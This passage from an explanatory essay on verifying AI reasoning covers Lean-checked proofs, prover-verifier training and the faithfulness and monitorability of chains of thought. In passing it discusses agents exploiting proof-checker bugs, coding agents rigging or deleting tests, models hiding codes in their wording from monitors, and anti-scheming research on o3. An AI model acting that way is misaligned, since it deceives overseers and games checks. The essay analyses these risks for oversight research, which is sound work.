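| Training | Right answer, hard (%) | Also valid, hard (%) | Right answer, extra (%) | Also valid, extra (%) |
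|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.31 | 21.97 | 86.96 | 11.87 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 | 83.15 | 10.45 |
| PRoSFI | 92.97 | 76.07 | 91.94 | 56.10 |

Before training, the model got 46% of the hard problems right, and only 9% of its outputs were both right and validly reasoned. The outcome reward doubled its accuracy but left most of its reasoning invalid. That was possible partly because the researchers had removed every problem whose answer was "uncertain". With only "true" and "false" left, a model could guess right half the time and never had to recognise when the premises didn't settle the answer.

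The invalid steps that Chen and colleagues describe are easy to miss. A model trained on outcomes was told that Miracle is community-oriented and inferred that Miracle is not self-centred and therefore selfless. In another problem, Alvaro faced adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing goals. The model concluded that Alvaro had overcome the challenge, which sounds natural but doesn't follow from the premises.

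The researchers also checked ten outputs from each method by hand. Eight of the outcome-reward outputs contained an invalid deduction, one had a misread premise and one was correct. Five of the PRoSFI outputs contained an invalid deduction, two had minor errors and three were correct. Chance could easily produce a difference between eight and five in samples this small. The case for PRoSFI therefore depends on the language model's judgements, which the researchers found accurate for the outcome-reward outputs and slightly too strict for the PRoSFI outputs.

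Half of the PRoSFI outputs were invalid even though the model had learned to write verified steps. Some may have failed the prover's check, since training didn't make the model perfect. But Chen and colleagues also point out that verified steps don't have to cover all of the reasoning. The prover checks only the list at the end, so a model can make a bad deduction in English and then write a list that passes the check.

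The prompt also gave the model the premises as formulas, which avoided most of the translation problem. To use the method on ordinary text, such as a medical report, a person or program would first have to translate the text into formulas.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematical reasoning needs less translation before a machine can check it, because the premises of a formal proof are axioms and definitions already written in a logical language. People mainly need to check that the final statement means what they think it means, so they can trust a machine-checked proof that nobody has read.

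On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

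Shortly before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, had warned that AI-written Lean code needs extra tests before anyone relies on it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on the basis of four such tests. The formal statement was right because it came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. The code compiled without errors on dozens of people's computers. Two programs confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independent checkers accepted every step.

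One checker might not have been enough, because the checker itself can have bugs. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in it during 2026. People worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Breitner responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. But *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official kernel had to check that proof, and that the proof assumes set theory is consistent. The result could therefore still be wrong, but only if several checkers written by different people in different programming languages all failed on the same proof.

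*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers finished in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months just to read all the lines.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It has two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The readable edition is longer because compressing an argument can make it harder to follow, as with the one-line solution of the triangle problem.

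Neither edition explains the ideas to someone who doesn't read Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The guide is an unfinished draft, so anyone who wants certainty still has to rely on the Lean code.

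A readable proof can still contain errors. A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, meant to prove the same hypothesis, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

Many mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. On that view, the checked proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true but leaves much of mathematicians' work undone. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise looked forward to people explaining the new ideas in the proof.

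### The proof and the search for it

The checks also reveal very little about how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. A checker tests whether each step in the finished text follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on which approaches failed, which steps began as guesses or where a person stepped in.

Sernau's version proves the same theorems, but it began as a rewrite of an existing proof. Torres also cites a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes between Alpöge's months of guiding Claude and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A proof checker would test proofs produced either way by the same standard.

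The Lean proof shows that the theorem is right but doesn't record the search that led to it, whereas MYCIN's explanations recorded which rules it had used but couldn't show that the rules were right. Someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need to know about the search, but it matters to anyone asking whether the same system would solve the next problem without months of expert guidance.

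### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. The best-known method is prover-verifier training, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prover is a language model that writes ordinary solutions, and the verifier is a smaller model that learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In some rounds the prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In other rounds it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on these to become harder to fool.

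Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people with limited time became worse at judging whether the model's solutions were correct. Prover-verifier training made people better at this, even though the verifier was a model and not a person. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with rewards for correct answers alone. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also reduced accuracy, but by less.

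Chen and colleagues' later results suggest that checkable reasoning needn't reduce accuracy. On the hard logic problems, the model trained with PRoSFI got slightly more answers right than the one trained on outcomes alone, and on the extra set it got about five percentage points more. They also tested puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With eight characters, accuracy was 97.38% for PRoSFI and 94.25% for the outcome reward, while the share of outputs that were both correct and valid was 80.94% for PRoSFI and 47.94% for the outcome reward. However, these are narrow problems with short proofs, and PRoSFI trained its model to produce reasoning that a program could check. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people found the reasoning easier to follow.

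## What makes stated reasoning faithful

Judging whether a text is faithful requires some knowledge of how the model produced its answer, whereas a proof can be checked from its text alone. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it names every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors worked together. The five lines about the triangle are faithful if, inside the model, the two legs determined the hypotenuse, the three sides determined the perimeter, and nothing else important affected the answer.

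Strictly speaking, faithfulness is a property of an explanation from a single run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model asked the same question twice can give different answers and explanations, so a faithful explanation of one run may be wrong about the next.

### Plausibility, honesty and monitorability

Readers can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, even if it convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also reject tests that rely on answers or explanations people have marked as correct, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do.

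An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the input words that supposedly led to its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, although the highlighted items played no part in producing the output.

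Honesty also differs from faithfulness, because speakers are honest when they say what they believe. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain injuries who give false explanations of their own behaviour and sincerely believe them, so their explanations are honest but unfaithful. Researchers can test whether a language model's explanations are faithful without settling the disputed question of whether it believes anything.

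A chain of thought is monitorable if it contains enough information for an observer to notice a given behaviour. If a coding agent writes that it will rig a test to pass because the user is in a hurry, when the real cause is that training rewarded passing tests, its explanation is unfaithful, but a supervisor who reads it can still catch the cheating. Barez and colleagues accept this use of chains of thought, since a monitor benefits as long as some sign of bad intent appears in the text. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. This can happen when the faithfulness test checks for one factor and the monitor needs to know about another.

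### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the point that researchers can record every number a network computes, which in one sense explains every answer perfectly. But nobody can understand such a record. Meteorologists have a similar problem with air molecules, and solve it by talking about pressure and wind. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple account of this kind is true of a complicated system when changing a factor in the account has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the system.

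Two models can give the same answers without reasoning alike. For example, a model that calculates the perimeters of triangles and a model that looks them up in a table could agree on every triangle in the table. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that models reason alike if they always give the same answers. To tell such models apart, researchers can change an intermediate step in each model's computation and check whether the answer changes.

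The simple account of the triangle solution, for legs a and b, is

$$c = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}, \qquad P = a+b+c$$

Suppose researchers think they have found the activations that hold the hypotenuse. They run the model on a triangle with legs 6 and 8, whose hypotenuse is 10 and whose perimeter is 24. Then they patch those activations into a run on the original question, where the legs are 5 and 12 and the perimeter is 30. If the account is right, the model should now add 5, 12 and 10 and print 27, which is not the perimeter of either triangle. If it still prints 30, the patched activations made no difference to the answer. If it prints 24, they probably held the whole perimeter.

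Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the model does what the account predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the account as exact if the predictions hold 100% of the time, and otherwise as approximate, with the percentage giving the degree. A low percentage may also mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place, since networks often spread one concept over many overlapping groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases.

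*Position* (2026) applies a similar idea without looking inside the model. If the model's stated reasoning treats a factor as decisive, the researchers change that factor in the prompt and check whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. This test is much easier to run, but it would not distinguish the model that calculates from the one with the table.

Stated reasoning is faithful if the factors it mentions had the effects it attributes to them and it omits no important ones. It can leave out nearly everything else that happens in the network, including the details of layers and activations.

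### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and procedural soundness.

*Causal relevance* requires that every step affect the answer. An informal test is to replace a step with its negation and see whether the answer changes. For example, line 4 of the triangle solution is relevant if changing it to "So c = 14" makes the model print 31 instead of 30, but not if the model prints 30 whatever the line contains.

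This test is stricter than the definition of faithfulness. The triangle may be so easy that a model works out the hypotenuse and the perimeter before it writes anything. The text then records a finished calculation, so editing it won't change the answer. But the hypotenuse did help to determine the answer, as line 4 indicates. The 2024 forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, uses cases like this to argue that a text can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Dependence doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because a model could hide a code in its choice of words and base its answer on the code, while the visible sentences show a derivation from Pythagoras' theorem.

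*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the text, which makes the transcript unfaithful. This definition suits someone who wants to be sure that no influence on the answer bypasses the text, but it counts some true descriptions of the reasoning as unfaithful. If faithfulness requires causal relevance, that requirement has to apply to whatever a step describes, not only to the written words.

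*Causal dependence* requires that the conclusion come from the reasons given. When the remark "my teacher says it's 30" is added to the question, the five lines meet this condition if changing the remark to 32 leaves the answer at 30, while changing the legs to 9 and 12 gives 36. They fail if the answer changes to match the remark. A text can meet the condition even if one of its steps contains an error. Barez and colleagues say this may be true of the solution that gives the hypotenuse as 16 and then adds 13, because the hypotenuse step still supports the conclusion despite its wrong result.

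*Completeness* requires the text to state every critical cause of the answer. Suppose a model recalls that 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a familiar right triangle and also checks this by squaring. To be complete, its text must include both. If it includes only the calculation, every line accurately describes what the model did, but a reader would expect it to do just as well with legs of 5.3 and 11.7, where there is nothing to recall. Barez and colleagues call such a text "lossy, not false".

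*Procedural soundness* requires that the reasoning meet the standards of its field. The original five lines meet those standards. A text that reads "c = 5 + 12 = 17, so the perimeter is 34" fails, because the hypotenuse is never the sum of the legs.

### Must faithful reasoning be good reasoning?

Suppose the model finds hypotenuses by adding the legs. If the longer leg is 15 instead of 12, the text implies a perimeter of 5 + 15 + 20 = 40, and the model prints 40. The text accurately explains the model's behaviour because it describes which factors the model uses and how it combines them. It also shows a developer exactly what to fix.

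Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about this case. They write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, but in the next paragraph they call the four conditions "jointly necessary". If all four are necessary, the text about adding the legs is unfaithful. The most likely explanation is that they want both true accounts of models and models whose reasoning is good enough for people to learn from. Soundness belongs to the second aim. In their one-sentence summary of faithfulness, they mention only causal factors and how those factors relate, not soundness.

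The summary is the better definition. Requiring soundness would make it impossible to explain a bad decision faithfully, which conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that mistakes need explaining too.

Bad reasoning can still be a clue that something unwritten contributed to the answer. In the solution with the hypotenuse of 16, the clue is that the steps don't lead to the answer. When a wrong rule leads to exactly the wrong answer the model gives, the mistake is no reason to doubt that the text is faithful.

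Other researchers also require faithful reasoning to be correct. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. Under the simpler one, a chain is faithful if its steps match the correct ones. The stronger one adds a test in which researchers alter an intermediate step and check how the answer responds, and any chain that meets it also meets the simpler one. Readers therefore have to check whether a "faithfulness" score measures a match with the model's computation or with the correct solution.

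### Parallel computation and sequential sentences

Barez and colleagues also argue that language models are badly built for explaining themselves. Many parts of the network work at the same time within a single pass. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may remember the answer, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division all at once. Because sentences come one after another, they argue, a written explanation can follow at most one of these routes and will usually omit others that influenced the answer.

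The computation is almost certainly parallel, since transformers work that way by design. It is less certain how many separate routes large models use, because much of the evidence comes from small ones such as Llama-2 7B, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. The passes themselves, however, happen in sequence. Nostalgebraist points out that long chains of calculation, in which each result depends on the last, have to go through the written tokens. On problems that need such chains, the order of the sentences may match the order of the computation quite well.

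A sequence of sentences can describe more than one route to an answer, just as a newspaper can report a football match in which 22 players were moving at once. Barez and colleagues themselves describe three parallel routes to 24 ÷ 3 in one sentence, and a model could in principle write that sentence too.

The omitted routes may not matter either. If all three produce the same quotient, "I divided 24 by 3" can be a correct abstraction, because changing either number has the expected effect. It becomes misleading for a division like 23.7 ÷ 3.1, where memory doesn't help and the model may do worse than its explanation suggests. In a related reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that turning parallel computation into a linear story requires compression, which makes the account incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

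This dispute is partly about the meaning of "faithful", since Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to be complete. But the distinction between partial and false accounts is still useful, because a reader can rely on what a partial account contains but has to discard a false one. Zaman and Srivastava admit that their method can't determine whether an incomplete text describes one of several routes or omits part of the only one.

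The argument also depends on what models can and tend to write. Their training text contains many descriptions of long division but hardly any of what a network does when it divides. A model explaining its arithmetic will therefore tend to describe the method taught in school, however it got the answer. This is a good reason to expect unfaithful explanations from models without special training, but it doesn't rule out faithful ones.

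### What people know about their own reasons

The human brain also does many things in parallel, as Barez and colleagues note, and people describe its work one sentence at a time. If parallel computation ruled out accurate reports, people couldn't give them either.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

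In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had mattered.

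Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by applying general theories of cause and effect rather than by observing their own reasoning. These explanations are accurate when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. The same account would fit a language model that says it did long division.

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests for the wrong thing, because introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not the causes that set it off. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers' explanations faithful, because a faithful explanation has to identify the causes.

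More recent evidence is more favorable to people's accounts of their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

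Other people saw the same choices and earned money for estimating the weights correctly. Their average correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers apparently knew something they couldn't have learned from general theories or from watching themselves choose. But the task made accurate reports fairly easy because it listed the attributes and told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Shoppers had no such reason to think about where the stockings lay. People seem to report well on factors they are deliberately weighing and badly on influences they haven't noticed.

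In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two products of the same kind, and gave each character random weights for five product attributes. The models trained on 5,000 of the characters' choices but never saw the weights. In separate conversations, the models then stated how heavily they would weigh each attribute when choosing for a character. These reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that the models' choices revealed. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about the products can't explain the result.

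The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations on the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. The models also answered a direct question about five listed attributes, which is much easier than explaining an arbitrary decision. Still, the experiment shows that a network can give a partly accurate account of a parallel computation, and that training can make that account more accurate.

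All these reports answer a question about how someone chooses or chose. A chain of thought comes before the model's answer, so it may be more like thinking aloud than like a shopper's explanation. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts the pessimism of the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson about verbal reports with the view of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who in 1984 called such reports a rich source of data.

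### Is the standard too strict?

Nostalgebraist argues in an essay that critics ask more of language models than of people. A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors. People aren't aware of all of them, and listing the ones they do know about could make an explanation extremely long. Nobody expects a person's explanation to be complete, so a model's omission is weak grounds for dismissing everything it writes.

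One of three replies from Barez and colleagues is that people in critical fields can cross-examine each other's accounts using evidence such as official documents, but often rely on a model's chain of thought without any such check. This is a good reason to check what models write, but a weaker reason to hold them to a stricter standard, because if outside evidence can make up for a doctor's imperfect self-knowledge, it can do the same for a model's.

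They also reply that training can, deliberately or by accident, teach a model to separate its real thoughts from what it says, whereas people don't normally learn to do this. People do have incentives to invent respectable reasons, but developers can apply such pressure to a model far more intensively than anyone can to a person. The essay largely agrees, and expects unfaithful text wherever training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. This reply justifies more suspicion of some models than of others, depending on how developers trained them.

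Barez and colleagues also reply that law and morality forbid inspecting people's thoughts at will, but researchers may inspect a model's activations, so they can test faithfulness, at least in principle. But Barez and colleagues concede that the most detailed methods scale poorly to large models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers still rely on indirect measures, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

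Faithfulness need not be all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because every explanation loses information and, they argue, must therefore be wrong for some inputs. But losing information doesn't necessarily cause errors. The formula for the perimeter leaves out all information about activations and could still be right for every triangle. Few models are likely to be so tidy, though, and Jacovi and Goldberg sensibly propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A developer might find that the five-line solution is a good account of what a model does with legs of 5.3 and 11.7, but a poor one for 5 and 12, where the model mostly retrieves a memorized answer.

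## When the written steps do part of the computing

A chain of thought can be a true account of a calculation that the model finished before it wrote anything, as may happen with the easy triangle. On harder tasks, a network may be unable to finish the work in one pass. It then has to write down intermediate results and use them in later passes, so the text helps produce the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, gives this as a reason to monitor chains of thought, since a monitor can read the reasoning that the model has to write down.

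### A chain of pointers

Suppose there are seven numbered boxes, and each contains the number of another box.

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The task is to start at box 3 and follow four pointers. Box 3 leads to 1, then 4, then 6, then 2, so the answer is 2. A model that writes out its steps can do one lookup per pass. It writes "1" on the first pass, looks in box 1 and writes "4" on the next, and so on. Following a thousand pointers would take a thousand tokens, but each pass would still need only one easy lookup.

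A model that has to answer immediately must do every lookup in one pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a lookup that depends on another must happen in a higher layer. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, so it can do at most 36 layers of work in sequence before producing a token. The numbers stored during earlier passes don't raise this limit, because what layer 10 computed for an earlier token can feed into layer 11 of the current pass, but never into layer 10 or below. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a written token.

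A network with 36 layers can follow more than 36 pointers by using a shortcut. It first works out where two pointers lead from every box at once. Two pointers lead from box 3 to box 4, for example, and from box 4 to box 2. Joining these double steps gives the answer, 3 → 4 → 2, after two rounds instead of four. Each further round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover 1,024 pointers. The shortcut needs a lot of room, since the network has to process all the boxes at the same time, on tokens that come after the whole list. Still, the number of steps a person would write down is a poor guide to how many a model needs to write.

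### What the theory proves

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) worked out how the number of tokens a transformer writes limits what it can compute. They studied transformers with a fixed number of layers and arithmetic precision that grows only slowly with the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems such transformers can solve |
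|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | All regular languages, and some other problems |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P |

These names stand for complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuit may become very wide, and its components may take a majority vote over many inputs. Multiplying two numbers and sorting a list are both in TC⁰. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one reading from left to right. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, which includes most of what people would call practical computation.

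Following pointers through a list of any length is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists think that some of these problems lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow pointers through lists of every length without writing intermediate steps.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a related result without that assumption. In their version of the task, each step has its own lookup table. A transformer with L layers can't do L steps in one go unless the lists of numbers it passes between layers grow very large as the input gets longer. The order of the tables prevents the doubling shortcut, because a language model can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones.

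Small trained networks behave much as the theory predicts. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained transformers with few layers on tasks such as carrying out a series of rearrangements. The networks did far better when they wrote out the intermediate results. But the proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can't establish how many steps a particular commercial model can carry out without writing them down.

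The argument from these results to a role for the written text is valid. If a task needs more sequential steps than a model can do in one pass, and the model solves it, then some intermediate results went through the written tokens. But the first premise is false for many tasks. A coding agent that decides to delete an inconvenient test may need hardly any sequential reasoning, so it could make that decision without writing about it. By the same logic, a model should be less able to use a cue without mentioning it when using the cue takes several steps. Even when the premise is true, the argument doesn't show which tokens carry the intermediate results or how they carry them.

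### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think and add one word. The person would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else understands, so an observer could easily misread the board.

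In computing, the state of a process is the information it needs to continue. A log records what has already happened. Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is a state and that people mistake it for a log. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. It starts with 1, and each later number comes from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

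The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five numbers to get 42, which is 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1. But nobody could be sure of the formula from the numbers alone. Another program might compute two numbers in each round and write only the second, giving 1, 5 and 42. (The paper lists this program's outputs as 1, 2 and 5, apparently by mistake.) A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract it again when it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and still report 42.

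The third program shows why the sequential argument doesn't establish faithfulness. The program can't work without the numbers it writes, but a reader who takes them literally will misread every one. In principle, a language model could also use a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something unrelated to reconsidering.

Levy and colleagues go further and say that the text is not a faithful explanation, but their examples show only that it *need not* be one. The first program's list, for example, is partial but not false, since those numbers did determine 42. The paper also mentions a reason to expect ordinary meanings. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which "so c = 13" usually comes before sentences that use 13, and a private code would go against that training or take extra work. Experiments are needed to find out how often models depart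 from ordinary meanings.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Researchers can test whether the content of the text matters by replacing it with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that the dots didn't improve their model's answers. The model evidently relied on something in the written steps and not just on the extra passes.

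In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that a model can learn to use dots before its answer to improve accuracy. They trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch on two artificial problems. In the first, called 3SUM, the model has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. With dots, accuracy reached 100% on lists where the same kind of model did much worse when it had to answer immediately. On the second problem, a disguised version of the task that uses pairs instead of triples, accuracy was about 94% with dots, 95% with written working and 79% with neither.

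Dots help with both problems because the model can check many combinations at once. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, but it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer, because the dot is the same whatever the network has computed. So a transformer with any polynomial number of dots stays within TC⁰. More dots let it check more triples at once, but they don't in general let it follow a longer chain of pointers.

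The models also had trouble learning to use filler tokens. They learned to replace written working with dots when the training data included working that split the problem into independent parts, but not when each step of the working depended on the last. For some time, this made filler tokens seem unlikely to matter outside the laboratory.

Larger models have since picked up some of this ability without special training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, and its accuracy was 45% (*Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats to Improve (No-CoT) Math Performance*, 2025). Accuracy rose to 51% when Greenblatt put filler text, such as a count upwards from 1, before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The gain is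 modest compared with what a real chain of thought provides, but it means that a model's improvement with extra text is not by itself evidence that the content of the text caused the improvement.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a model on working that looked right but belonged to a different problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program called A* solved each maze and produced a trace of which squares it considered, how far each was from the start, and an estimate of the distance left. The researchers trained one transformer, with about half a billion parameters, on mazes with their traces and solutions. For a second, they kept the mazes and solutions but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a record of the search through some other maze. They trained a third on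 the mazes and solutions alone.

On new mazes of the same kind, the models trained on correct and on shuffled traces both solved about half, while the model trained on solutions alone solved only about 4%. On mazes built by one very different method, the model trained on shuffled traces solved roughly a quarter, and the model trained on correct traces solved only 2 or 3%. So the traces helped a lot, even when they didn't describe a search of the maze being solved.

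Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a valid path, or a valid trace followed by an invalid path. A program could check each trace against the rules of A*, so this part of the finding doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

It is less clear what the shuffled traces were doing. They may have served mainly as filler that gave the network more places to compute, or they may have carried information about the right maze in a form the A* checker couldn't detect. Either would explain the result, and in either case Stechly and colleagues showed that written steps can be useful even when they are meaningless at face value.

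These models never learned English, however, so they had not already learned to connect the words in a trace with a maze. A large language model has learned a great deal about what words mean before reinforcement learning starts. Levy and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still gave accurate answers, so the effect isn't limited to mazes. These results show what training can produce, but they don't establish that an ordinary reasoning model's text about a triangle is about something else.

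### Chains of thought that are hard to read

Outcome rewards do nothing to keep a model's working readable, and R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early sign of this problem. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found stranger text in OpenAI's o3 (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers" far more often than ordinary writers do, sometimes in strings with no obvious grammar. Some of these words seemed to have fairly regular uses, but the researchers couldn't always work out what a passage meant.

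Arun Jose (2025) compared 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of them wrote some working that was hard to follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. Claude models were the exception. The working tended to become less legible on harder questions, where readers most need help.

Jose then made a model answer using only the legible parts of its working, and accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests the strange passages contributed to the answers. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. One might expect them to be right more often if the odd language were an efficient private code. Perhaps the passages contain a few useful results among a lot of irrelevant text, or perhaps cutting text from the middle of a chain confuses the model whatever the text contained.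 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

An unreadable chain of thought doesn't help the person reading it, but it can still be consistent with the sequential argument's conclusion, because the results went through the tokens.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

The argument also depends on the number of layers limiting each pass. Developers can raise that limit by sending the lists of numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This technique is called *recurrent depth* or a *looped transformer*. If a 36-layer model runs its middle 12 layers three times, each pass goes through 12 + 36 + 12 = 60 layers, with no increase in the model's parameters.

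Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model of this kind in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The model has eight distinct layers, and the middle four can run 32 times, which gives a depth of 132 layers. Its scores on reasoning tests generally improved with more repetitions.

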